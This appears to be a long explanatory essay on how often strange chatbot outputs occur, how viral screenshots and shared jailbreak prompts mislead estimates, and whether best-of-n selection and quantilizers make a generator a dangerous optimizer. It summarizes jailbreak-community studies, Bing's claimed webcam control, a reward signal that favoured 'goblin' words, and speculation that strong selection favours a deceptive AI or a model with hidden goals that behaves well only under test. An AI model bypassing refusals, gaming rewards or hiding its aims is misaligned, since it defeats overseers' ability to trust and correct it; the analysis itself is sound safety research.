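Users who share a reply change what other people see. If they share a prompt, readers can use it themselves, which also changes what the model writes.

Suppose people trying their own wordings get a certain output once in a million tries, and together they make a million tries a day. If each try is an independent draw, we would expect the output once a day on average. Then one user finds a wording that works half the time and posts it. Ten people copy it on the first day, and the number of copies triples daily.

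| Day after posting | Tries with the copied prompt | Occurrences from copies | Independent-draw forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 270 | 135 | 1 |
| 8 | 21,870 | 10,900 | 1 |

Over the eight days, the copied prompt produces the output about 16,400 times, compared with a forecast of eight. Copies become the main source of the output once they make up more than two in every million tries. Forecasts from test queries have the same weakness, because nobody was using the prompt during the test. The total also depends heavily on how quickly the developer responds. If the developer blocks the prompt after five days instead of eight, the total falls to about 600.

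Sharing can make an output look stranger than it is. The News International's *ChatGPT's 'fake goodbye' trend goes viral* (2026) describes a harmless 2026 trend in which users told ChatGPT that they were about to delete the app, then posted its reply, a personal farewell built from details of their past chats. One repost passed 14 million views, and some viewers took a popular video of such a reply literally until its creator explained that it was a trend. A viewer who didn't know about the prompt might have thought the farewell was a rare event, when many people were getting one on request.

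### What studies of jailbreak communities measured

Some communities search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's refusals. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in open datasets. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks and sorted the jailbreaks into 131 clusters of related prompts, which they call "communities".

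Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 did so only once, while 28 kept working on them for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. Reddit and Discord supplied most of the prompts until August 2023, but from September more than three quarters came from websites that collect prompts.

Shen and colleagues tested the prompts on a fixed set of questions to measure their success rates, which individual posts can't establish. The five most effective prompts worked 95% of the time on two OpenAI models, and the oldest of the five had stayed online for more than 240 days. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, success rates fell below 10% for about 71% of the prompts. The collection contains only prompts that somebody thought worth sharing, so it can't show how many wordings people tried and abandoned for each one that worked.

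*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes a website that ran from early 2023 to 2024, where users voted for prompts that worked and against those that failed. They could change their votes later. The site listed prompts by net votes, which the paper treats as a signal of cumulative success. Net votes also depend on how many people try a prompt. If everyone votes honestly, a prompt that works for 60% of 1,000 people scores 200, while one that works for 95% of 100 people scores 90.

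Schaeffer and colleagues note that when researchers have made repeated attempts themselves, the negative logarithm of the average success rate has followed a power law in the number of attempts for most models.

### What a viral screenshot can establish

A genuine screenshot proves only that the output had a nonzero probability for one model, in one conversation, under one set of settings, which is true of any output those settings allow. It doesn't show how many people tried and got nothing unusual.

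Suppose a service handles 90 billion messages a month, and users post 1% of the strange replies they get.

| Rate of the strange reply | Occurrences in a month | Expected posts | Chance of at least one post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 million | 900,000 | >99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 90,000 | 900 | >99.9% |
| 1 in a billion | 90 | 0.9 | 59% |

A post is only 1.7 times as likely to appear under the highest rate as under the lowest, so seeing one barely helps to distinguish a common fault from a one-in-a-billion output. The number of separate posts is far more informative, but once a post goes viral, people copy its prompt or imitate it, so later reports are no longer independent.

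The screenshot may also be a forgery. Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* examined claims that users had got McDonald's customer-service assistant to debug code. The posts making this claim all used the same image as proof, so they amounted to one report. An unnamed source told the magazine that an internal investigation had found no evidence of the exploit. A month earlier, a Chipotle spokeswoman had called a similar screenshot of its bot "Photoshopped" and said the bot could not write code.

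The most direct way for an outsider to estimate p is to repeat the prompt and count the results. One question that spread online asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many chatbots recommended walking, which leaves the car at home. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* put the question to each model once, and 42 gave the wrong answer. When each model was asked ten more times, five were right every time, 33 were never right and 15 gave a mixture. One model was right on the first call but wrong on all ten later ones, so a screenshot of its first answer would have been misleading.

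An academic pilot study, *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), tested one Claude model on a version of the question 20 times under each of several conditions. Without extra instructions on how to reason, the model still tended to recommend walking. The viral answer was therefore a common fault in models of the time. But Wunderlich goes too far in concluding that the correct answer isn't accessible to the 33 models that never gave it, because ten failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence.

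A fair repetition also needs the full transcript, because earlier messages, stored memories and hidden instructions all affect p. Business Today's *Google Gemini’s KFC conversation takes an awkward turn* covers screenshots, viewed 14.7 million times, in which Google's chatbot appears to threaten a user who kept asking the same question about a restaurant's name. When Business Today asked Gemini whether it could write such a threat, it replied that it could not and that the screenshots were staged. The outlet acknowledges that these replies don't establish whether the screenshots are genuine. Replaying the whole conversation many times would have been a better test.

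Without a post's history, readers may also be unable to tell that a person wrote it. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) studied a social network for AI agents, where posts about machine consciousness and a new religion had made headlines. It used the timing of each agent's posts to judge whether a person was intervening. None of the six viral phenomena it examined began with a clearly autonomous agent, and four showed strong signs of human involvement. Irregular timing is indirect evidence of human intervention, but the finding is a reason to ask for the instructions behind a post before treating it as spontaneous.

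### The Bing chatbot in February 2023

Microsoft's Bing chatbot became famous for strange replies within days of its release. According to *Bing Unbound*, it produced a claim that it had controlled its developers' webcams when a reporter at *The Verge* asked for gossip about Microsoft. It produced declarations of love after a *New York Times* reporter discussed psychology with it and asked about its inner desires. Prakash (2023) cites a third exchange, in which the chatbot's output described it as "betrayed and angry" after its user turned out to be a journalist.

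Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, gave two explanations. Sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages. Microsoft added that the copying took a lot of prompting, so "most of you won't run into it". In a follow-up post, Microsoft announced limits of five exchanges per session and 50 per day, and reported that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

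*Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions* (Comeau, 2023) reports a company spokesperson's statement that 90% of sessions had fewer than 15 messages. If one in 100 of the longer sessions went badly wrong, that would be about one session in 1,000 overall. A reporter who pressed the chatbot for hours would have had much higher odds of seeing a failure, and Comeau admits to pestering it before it gave him strange answers. Microsoft's figures support its claim that most users were unaffected, but they don't give a failure rate because they don't include how many of the long sessions went wrong.

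### Cases from 2025 and 2026

In the summer of 2025, Google's Gemini produced long passages of self-criticism. PC Gamer describes one user who left Gemini working in a code editor on a software bug and returned to a log of repeated failures and increasingly extreme insults that Gemini had directed at itself. Ars Technica's *Google Gemini struggles to write code* reports that the phrase "I am a disgrace" appeared more than 80 times in a row. A phrase that has just appeared many times is likely to appear again, so these repetitions were not 80 separate rare events.

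Other users had seen similar behaviour. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug* (2025) describes a screenshot from June, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173* records reports from June to early August. Reports from different users over two months suggest a recurring fault rather than a single rare sample. Google blamed a bug that caused endless loops and told Ars Technica that it affected less than 1% of Gemini traffic. In a billion messages, that limit would allow almost ten million occurrences.

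Less is known about a case from January 2026. Capital News' *AI chatbot insults user, calling request ‘stupid’ and saying ‘get lost’* (2026) reports that Yuanbao, a chatbot from the Chinese company Tencent, insulted a user who wanted help with a faulty emoji feature. An apology posted in Yuanbao's name attributed the insult to a rare system anomaly and said that neither the user's actions nor human intervention had caused it. The apology is good evidence that the screenshots were genuine, but it gave no figure for how rare the anomaly was. The user has since deleted the original post, so the conversation is harder to reconstruct.

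OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is more informative because it draws on the company's logs. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation. OpenAI checked for verbal habits and found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. It later found that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so mentions per reply were about 78 times as frequent with this personality as without it.

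OpenAI traced the models' habit of mentioning goblins to training. A reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style had scored replies with creature words above other replies to the same task in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. Users' screenshots could show that goblins kept appearing, but not why. Measuring how often they appeared, and with which settings, required the logs.

### How crowds find faults and favour ordinary answers

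Users who share strange outputs also help find faults early. If a fault occurs once in a million messages, a developer who tests 10,000 messages has a 1% chance of seeing it. With three billion messages a day, users would meet it about 3,000 times a day, and if they posted 1% of these cases, the first post would appear within about an hour on average. Microsoft made a similar argument for public testing in its first-week post, saying the work could not happen solely in the lab. A developer can also find and block a jailbreak more easily if it is posted publicly than if its discoverer keeps it private.

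Fixes can still take months. OpenAI first measured the rise in mentions of goblins in November 2025 and retired the Nerdy personality the following March. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, and that model had the habit too.

Users probably select ordinary replies in most cases. Someone who wants a standard cover letter will discard an eccentric draft, and many people accept the first adequate answer. Microsoft reported that 71% of ratings of Bing's early answers were positive, and that the vast majority of users found what they wanted within five exchanges.

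The choice rule from *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* applies whether users like or dislike odd replies. Suppose 10% of a model's replies are odd, and a user chooses among four replies with τ at 0.5. If odd replies have a reward one point above the others, the user picks one 25% of the time. If their reward is one point lower, the user picks one 2% of the time. If the next model learned to reproduce exactly what users picked, odd replies would make up 54% of picks in a second round in the first case and 0.3% in the second. OpenAI describes a similar loop behind the goblins, with a reward signal instead of users selecting the replies. Replies with creature words scored well, some of them became training examples, and later models used the words more often.

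## Whether a typical generator with strong selection is an atypical optimizer

A system can regularly return extraordinary text even if its model writes mostly ordinary text, as long as software or people choose among enough of the model's outputs. Researchers disagree about how to judge the combined system of model, scorer and selection rule. Some regard it as a powerful optimizer, whatever the model is like by itself, while others think it stays nearly as safe as the model.

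### Optimization power in bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposes judging an optimizer by how small a target it hits. He ranks the possible outcomes by preference and takes the probability that an outcome at least as good as the one achieved would occur without an optimizer. *Optimization power* is the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of achieving the second best of eight outcomes that are equally likely without an optimizer. The probability of doing at least that well is one in four, so the optimization power is two bits.

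A system that reliably returns one-in-a-billion answers has about 30 bits of optimization power, whether a single mind works out each answer or a program discards a billion failures to find it. On this view, it doesn't matter that the discarded drafts were ordinary, because only the returned answer affects anyone.

In best-of-n, a fresh draw does at least as well as a winner at quantile u with probability 1 − u, so the winner's optimization power is −log₂(1 − u) bits. Its average over many runs is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n nats.

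| Draws (n) | Average optimization power |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 bits |
| 100 | 7.5 bits |
| 1,000 | 10.8 bits |
| 1 million | 20.8 bits |
| 1 billion | 30.7 bits |

At large n, each doubling of the number of draws adds one bit, and the total is about 2.3 bits above the KL divergence. Stepwise search needs far less text per bit. With a perfect scorer for each step, it finds the twenty-step proof described earlier, which takes 66 bits of selection, by generating about as much text as ten complete proofs. Choosing the best of ten complete outputs gives about four bits.

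One weakness of the measure is that an unselected draw averages 1.4 bits through luck alone, as the first row of the table shows. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post object that the formula leaves out the number of trials. A one-in-a-million reply has 20 bits whether a program chose it from a million drafts or one of a million users happened to receive it. A single result is therefore weak evidence about the process behind it, and an average over many runs is more informative. Another commenter points out that a weak result can even be evidence against an optimizer. If any optimizer that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, a ten-bit result suggests that none was at work, even though chance produces a result that good only once in 1,024 tries.

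A later comment distinguishes a process's power, meaning what it achieves, from its effort, meaning the resources it uses. In these terms, best-of-n can be powerful, but only with enormous effort.

### Which baseline to use

The number of bits also depends on what would have happened without optimization. The next table compares four baselines for the 500-token proof that depends on three unlikely decisions. The figure for human writing is a guess, and the others follow from the earlier assumptions.

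| Baseline | Chance of a correct proof | Optimization power |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens picked at random from 100,000 | 10^−2,292 | 7,600 bits |
| A random passage of human writing | 10^−15 | 50 bits |
| The model's answer to a plain request | 5 × 10^−10 | 31 bits |
| The model's answer when the prompt states the three decisions | 0.5 | 1 bit |

Training accounts for more than 99% of the optimization if the baseline is random tokens, since even a dull paragraph of correct English is highly optimized by that measure. If the baseline is instead the model's own answers, selection accounts for all of it. Yudkowsky recognises a version of this problem, in which people take a base level of intelligence for granted and so give little credit for solutions that seem obvious to them, even though a chimpanzee or a snail might never find them.

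One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* calls finding the right default distribution "the entire problem". The commenter's example is getting a taco, which is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the same achievement can have very different optimization power in different places. Another commenter objects that knowing how a process works makes its results less surprising, which would seem to make the process less of an optimizer. The reply is that the measure depends on how surprising the result would be without the optimizer, and knowing how the optimizer works doesn't change that.

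Anyone with access to a language model can easily obtain at least one baseline by fixing the prompt and settings and sampling. But measuring against this baseline can miss optimization that happened earlier. Suppose a developer trains a new model to imitate the winners of best-of-1,000 perfectly. Users receive exactly the same distribution of text as before, but the average optimization measured against the new model's own outputs falls from 10.8 bits to 1.4 bits, the average for an unselected draw.

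### Quantilizers and expected cost

The argument for calling the system mild is that selection can change little compared with unrestricted optimization. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as a way to limit optimization. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of a distribution of actions, ranked by expected utility (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). The distribution could weight actions by how likely a person is to take them.

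Restricting the choice to the top fraction q makes each remaining action 1/q times as likely as before, and no action can gain more than that. Let D(a) be the trusted distribution's probability for action a, Q(a) the quantilizer's probability for it, and c(a) a cost that is never negative. Then

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)c(a) = (1/q) × the expected cost under D.

Picking from the top 10% of actions therefore causes at most ten times as much harm on average as following the trusted distribution, and picking from the top 1% causes at most 100 times as much. Suppose human traders cause a billion-dollar market crash once in a million decisions, an average cost of $1,000 per decision. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 then has an average crash cost of at most $100,000 per decision, even if its scorer ranks crashes above all other actions, which would make a maximizer cause a crash every time.

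The bound holds for any scorer and doesn't require a list of dangerous actions. It also covers indirect dangers. A system designed to accept any good enough result might build a maximizer to get one, but a quantilizer will rarely do so if building a maximizer is rare enough in the trusted distribution.

Best-of-n makes any output at most n times as likely as the generator does, so its expected cost has the same bound as a quantilizer's, with n in place of 1/q. For the same bound, its picks rank slightly lower on average. With 100 draws, the winner comes from the top 1% only 63% of the time, and its average quantile is 0.990. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 always picks from the top 1%, so its average quantile is 0.995. MIRI reports Taylor's result that quantilization is optimal among strategies that limit expected cost in this way.

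### Where the cost bound fails

Learning from human text doesn't by itself make a model's outputs trustworthy. If one output in 1,000 has a dangerous flaw that the scorer rewards, best-of-1,000 can return a flawed output 63% of the time without violating the bound.

The average cost under the base distribution can also be too uncertain for the bound to help. If each disaster costs a billion dollars and a thousand draws produce none, the disaster rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 by the rule of three. That would be an average cost of $3 million per draw, before selection multiplies it.

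Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, identifies a less obvious condition. He splits true performance into an explicit reward, which the system can see, and a hidden part, which it can't. The hidden part averages at least −k over human demonstrations and is never higher than c. Following Taylor, Carey shows that a quantilizer's average true performance is at least

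average explicit reward − k/q − c(1 − q)/q.

Suppose the explicit reward averages 10 over all demonstrations, 30 over the top tenth and 40 over the top hundredth, and k is 1.

| Rule | Guaranteed performance if c = 0 | If c = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate all demonstrations | 9 | 9 |
| Pick from the top 10% | 20 | −25 |
| Pick from the top 1% | −60 | −555 |

Moderate selection gives the best guarantee in the first column, and imitation gives the best in the second. Hidden benefits in ordinary demonstrations can offset hidden harms in the top-ranked ones, making the overall average look acceptable. A quantilizer then keeps the harms and discards the benefits. If hidden benefits have no upper limit, only imitation has any guarantee.

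Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated games with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a walking robot was rewarded for how far it leaned forward, and a system trained to maximize that reward leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers achieved better true performance than maximizers in all three games. In the walking game, only one quantilizer setting did substantially better than imitation. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including the only one where the theoretical guarantee applied.

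Repeated selection weakens the bound further, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose an assistant skips a safety check in 5% of decisions, and its scorer gives skipping a higher score because it saves time. With q = 0.1, which allows up to a tenfold increase per decision, the assistant can skip up to half of its checks. The chance of skipping twenty in a row then rises from about 10^−26 to about one in a million, a factor of about 10^20. Each skip looks like something people do, but almost nobody skips twenty checks in a row. Quantilizing over complete plans would restore the tenfold limit, but the system would then have to choose all its actions at once.

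### Whether danger rises with power

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, the AI researcher Adam Jermyn argues that selection gains little over sampling directly from a generative model, one that produces outputs resembling its training data. A single draw from a model of good people's plans is about as safe as a good person, and about as unlikely to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry. Selection moves away from the distribution people had reason to trust, which makes both extraordinary solutions and extraordinary harms more likely, so a more powerful quantilizer is also more dangerous.

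Jermyn also thinks the gain is too small to justify the extra sampling. Picking from the top 1/1,024 of a distribution adds ten bits of optimization power but takes about a thousand draws per answer. He suspects developers would get more from a larger model or longer training.

His third concern is that selection may change what kind of agent the text depicts. A model asked for a capable biologist's plan usually writes as a plausible human. Strong selection might favour text that depicts the same biologist doing the best work of their life, or a deceptive AI pretending to be a biologist. The next table uses invented success rates and assumes that one draw in ten million depicts such an AI and the rest depict people.

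| Standard that the plan must meet | Human depiction meets it | AI depiction meets it | AI share of accepted plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 in 100 | 90% | 1 in 110,000 |
| Excellent | 1 in a million | 50% | 5% |
| Beyond known human work | 1 in a billion | 30% | 97% |

Raising the standard changes the mix of accepted plans even though the model stays the same. But this result depends on the table's assumption that the model writes much better plans when depicting an AI. A model cannot give a character knowledge that the model itself lacks. If the model's ability limits both kinds of depiction equally, the AI share stays at one in ten million at every standard.

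A commenter on the post replies that quantilizers were meant to be safer than maximizers when the base distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering, and were never meant to make generative models safer. The commenter thinks unsafe training data is a bigger problem than the statistical trade-off, and suggests training a second model on the filtered outputs to avoid repeated sampling.

Another commenter says the guarantee requires a limit on each action's hidden cost, and Jermyn doubts that useful limits exist. Carey's version instead requires knowing the average cost under the trusted distribution, so a single action's cost can be any size. In practice, though, nobody can learn that average by sampling if a few extremely rare actions account for most of it.

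A third reply is to raise the standard gradually. The model's outputs are added to its training data, so that asking for a fairly good biologist produces better work over time and the user never has to ask for something extremely improbable. Jermyn concedes that this seems better than asking directly for a superhuman plan, but he expects a smooth path could still lead from ordinary human behaviour to a dangerous model.

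### How far imitation of people can go

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher (alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), argues that imitation of people can safely supply only a few bits. Suppose researchers ask a model to predict their own published solution to the alignment problem some decades from now. If the model estimates that humanity has a one-in-32 chance of surviving advanced AI, a future in which humanity survives is five bits away from the expected one. If the chance is one in a million, the gap is 20 bits, and the futures in which humanity survives may mostly involve strange events such as an asteroid strike. Few of them would contain researchers working quietly for decades. In the more likely futures, the "researcher" might be an AI imitating one.

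Wentworth still considers imitation the best of the simple proposals, particularly for predicting work in the near future. Replies to him distinguish how improbable a world is from how hard it is to imagine. A particular pattern of rain and sun over 20 days may have a one-in-a-million probability, but a model can easily continue a story that contains it. Bits therefore measure how much a request narrows the possibilities, not how much intelligence the answer takes. Another suggestion is to simulate a researcher who relives the same short period many times, each time with written notes from earlier rounds, so that the model doesn't have to predict a distant future.

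*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) makes the most detailed case for continuing with imitation. It treats a language model as a predictor of what text the world would produce, and prompts as observations about that world. It proposes prompting the model to predict people doing useful work in circumstances where there is no powerful AI. Hubinger and colleagues think this is the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from such models, partly because the simple objective of predicting text seems less likely than other training objectives to produce a model with hidden goals.

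Hubinger and colleagues' main worry is similar to Jermyn's. They think a prompt that implies extraordinary research may lead a model to predict an AI author. Someone who read an exceptionally strong chess game in 1990 would have assumed that people played it, but in 2022 the player was almost certainly a computer. They expect the danger to begin when a prompt asks for better work than people are likely to produce. They suggest labelling training text with its date and source, so that a prompt can specify the intended author more reliably.

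Prompting for quality also differs from selecting for it, because a prompt can make a model likely to claim success without making it likely to succeed. Selection with an accurate scorer requires the result to work. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", GPT-3.5 wrote that no single solution exists. When Hubinger and colleagues added the name of a research organisation to the title, it wrote the introduction to a report claiming to have a solution. They say they can't tell whether this was the model's best attempt.

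### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski argues that "optimizer" covers two kinds of process. A *selection* process can produce any candidate, test it and try another, and only the final choice counts. A *control* process, such as a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path. Each decision has consequences and affects which options remain, and the process gets feedback as it goes.

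Best-of-n is close to pure selection, because no draft affects the quality of the next and the discarded drafts have no effect. It also has an explicit baseline, since the selected output can be compared with a random draw. For a controller, observers have to decide what would have happened otherwise. Demski calls a single filter a limited form of optimization and contrasts it with natural selection, which filters repeatedly.

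The categories can overlap. A chess program selects among many possible moves but has to commit to each one it plays, so it is a controller with a search inside. Demski doesn't claim to have a formal definition and says he remains somewhat confused about the distinction.

A system that returns one text and stops seems to differ in kind from one that acts, observes and selects again. For example, a text generator can write all million combinations for a six-digit lock, but if its scorer has no information about the lock, the one it returns has a one-in-a-million chance of working. An agent that can try combinations opens the lock within a million attempts. If the lock also clicks at each correct digit, the agent needs at most 60 attempts. The agent does better because observing the lock gives it a scorer that the text generator lacked.

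Acting also carries risks that selection avoids. Trying a wrong combination, unlike writing one down, might set off an alarm. The boundary between a text generator and a controller depends on people as well as software. If a user tries each of a chatbot's suggestions and reports back what happened, the chatbot becomes part of a controller.

*Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* suggests that systems that evaluate many candidates are more brittle and more likely to fail catastrophically in unfamiliar situations than equally capable controllers. This would be a reason to worry about selection itself, but the post presents it as an uncertain intuition. In the comments, Wentworth objects to defining search by the number of candidates. He defines it as any general method that takes a wide range of objectives and returns good solutions, and he considers testing candidates one by one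 only its crudest form. Best-of-n would count as search under either definition, but an efficient planner might count only under Wentworth's.

A separate distinction is whether a model's optimization is *downstream* of imitation, meaning it plans because it is imitating people who plan, or *upstream*, meaning it imitates people because doing so serves an aim of its own. A participant in an online debate about imitation judged language models to be mostly downstream, because it was easier to make them solve problems by having them imitate human problem-solving. That evidence is weaker for models that have since had extensive reinforcement learning. Others in the debate find the distinction confusing, since a perfect imitation of an optimizer is also an optimizer.

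The distinction matters here because the cost bound assumes that the base distribution stays the same. If a model had its own aim and behaved well only during tests, the tests would measure the wrong distribution. Adding an external scorer to an honest imitator doesn't create this problem. The scorer's errors can favour bad drafts, but nothing leads the model to tailor its drafts to the scorer.

### What the sides disagree about

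The right baseline depends on the purpose of the comparison, so experiments can't settle the choice. For someone deciding whether to add a selector to a model already in use, the baseline is the model's own outputs, while for someone deciding whether to build the system at all, it is what people could do without the system. Once the baseline is fixed, sampling can measure how much selection adds, down to probabilities of about 1/n, where n is the number of draws.

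Developers can estimate a scorer's false acceptance rate for short programs and many mathematical answers because they can collect outputs they know are wrong. They may have no reliable set of wrong examples for long-term plans that no expert can evaluate, and optimists and pessimists about selection have the least evidence about these plans.

Repetition is easier to check, because a system's records can show how many times it selects, whether later prompts contain earlier winners, and whether its actions change what it sees next. A single selection among n independent drafts makes any output at most n times as likely, which supports the mild view as long as n times the chance of a dangerous output stays small. When an agent selects at every step, these limits multiply and the combined limit is soon too loose to rule out much, so Yudkowsky's view is the better guide.

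Researchers could also partly measure whether rare draws differ in kind from common ones. They could collect the winners of best-of-10, best-of-100 and best-of-1,000, hide which is which, and have reviewers look for deception or other unwanted features. If these features became more common as n grew, that would support Jermyn's concern. Collecting 1,000 winners of best-of-1,000 takes a million draws, and if reviewers found no unwanted features in those winners, the true rate of such features among best-of-1,000 winners could still be as high as 0.3%. The result would also not extend to best-of-a-million, whose winners come from a part of the distribution that the test would hardly have sampled.
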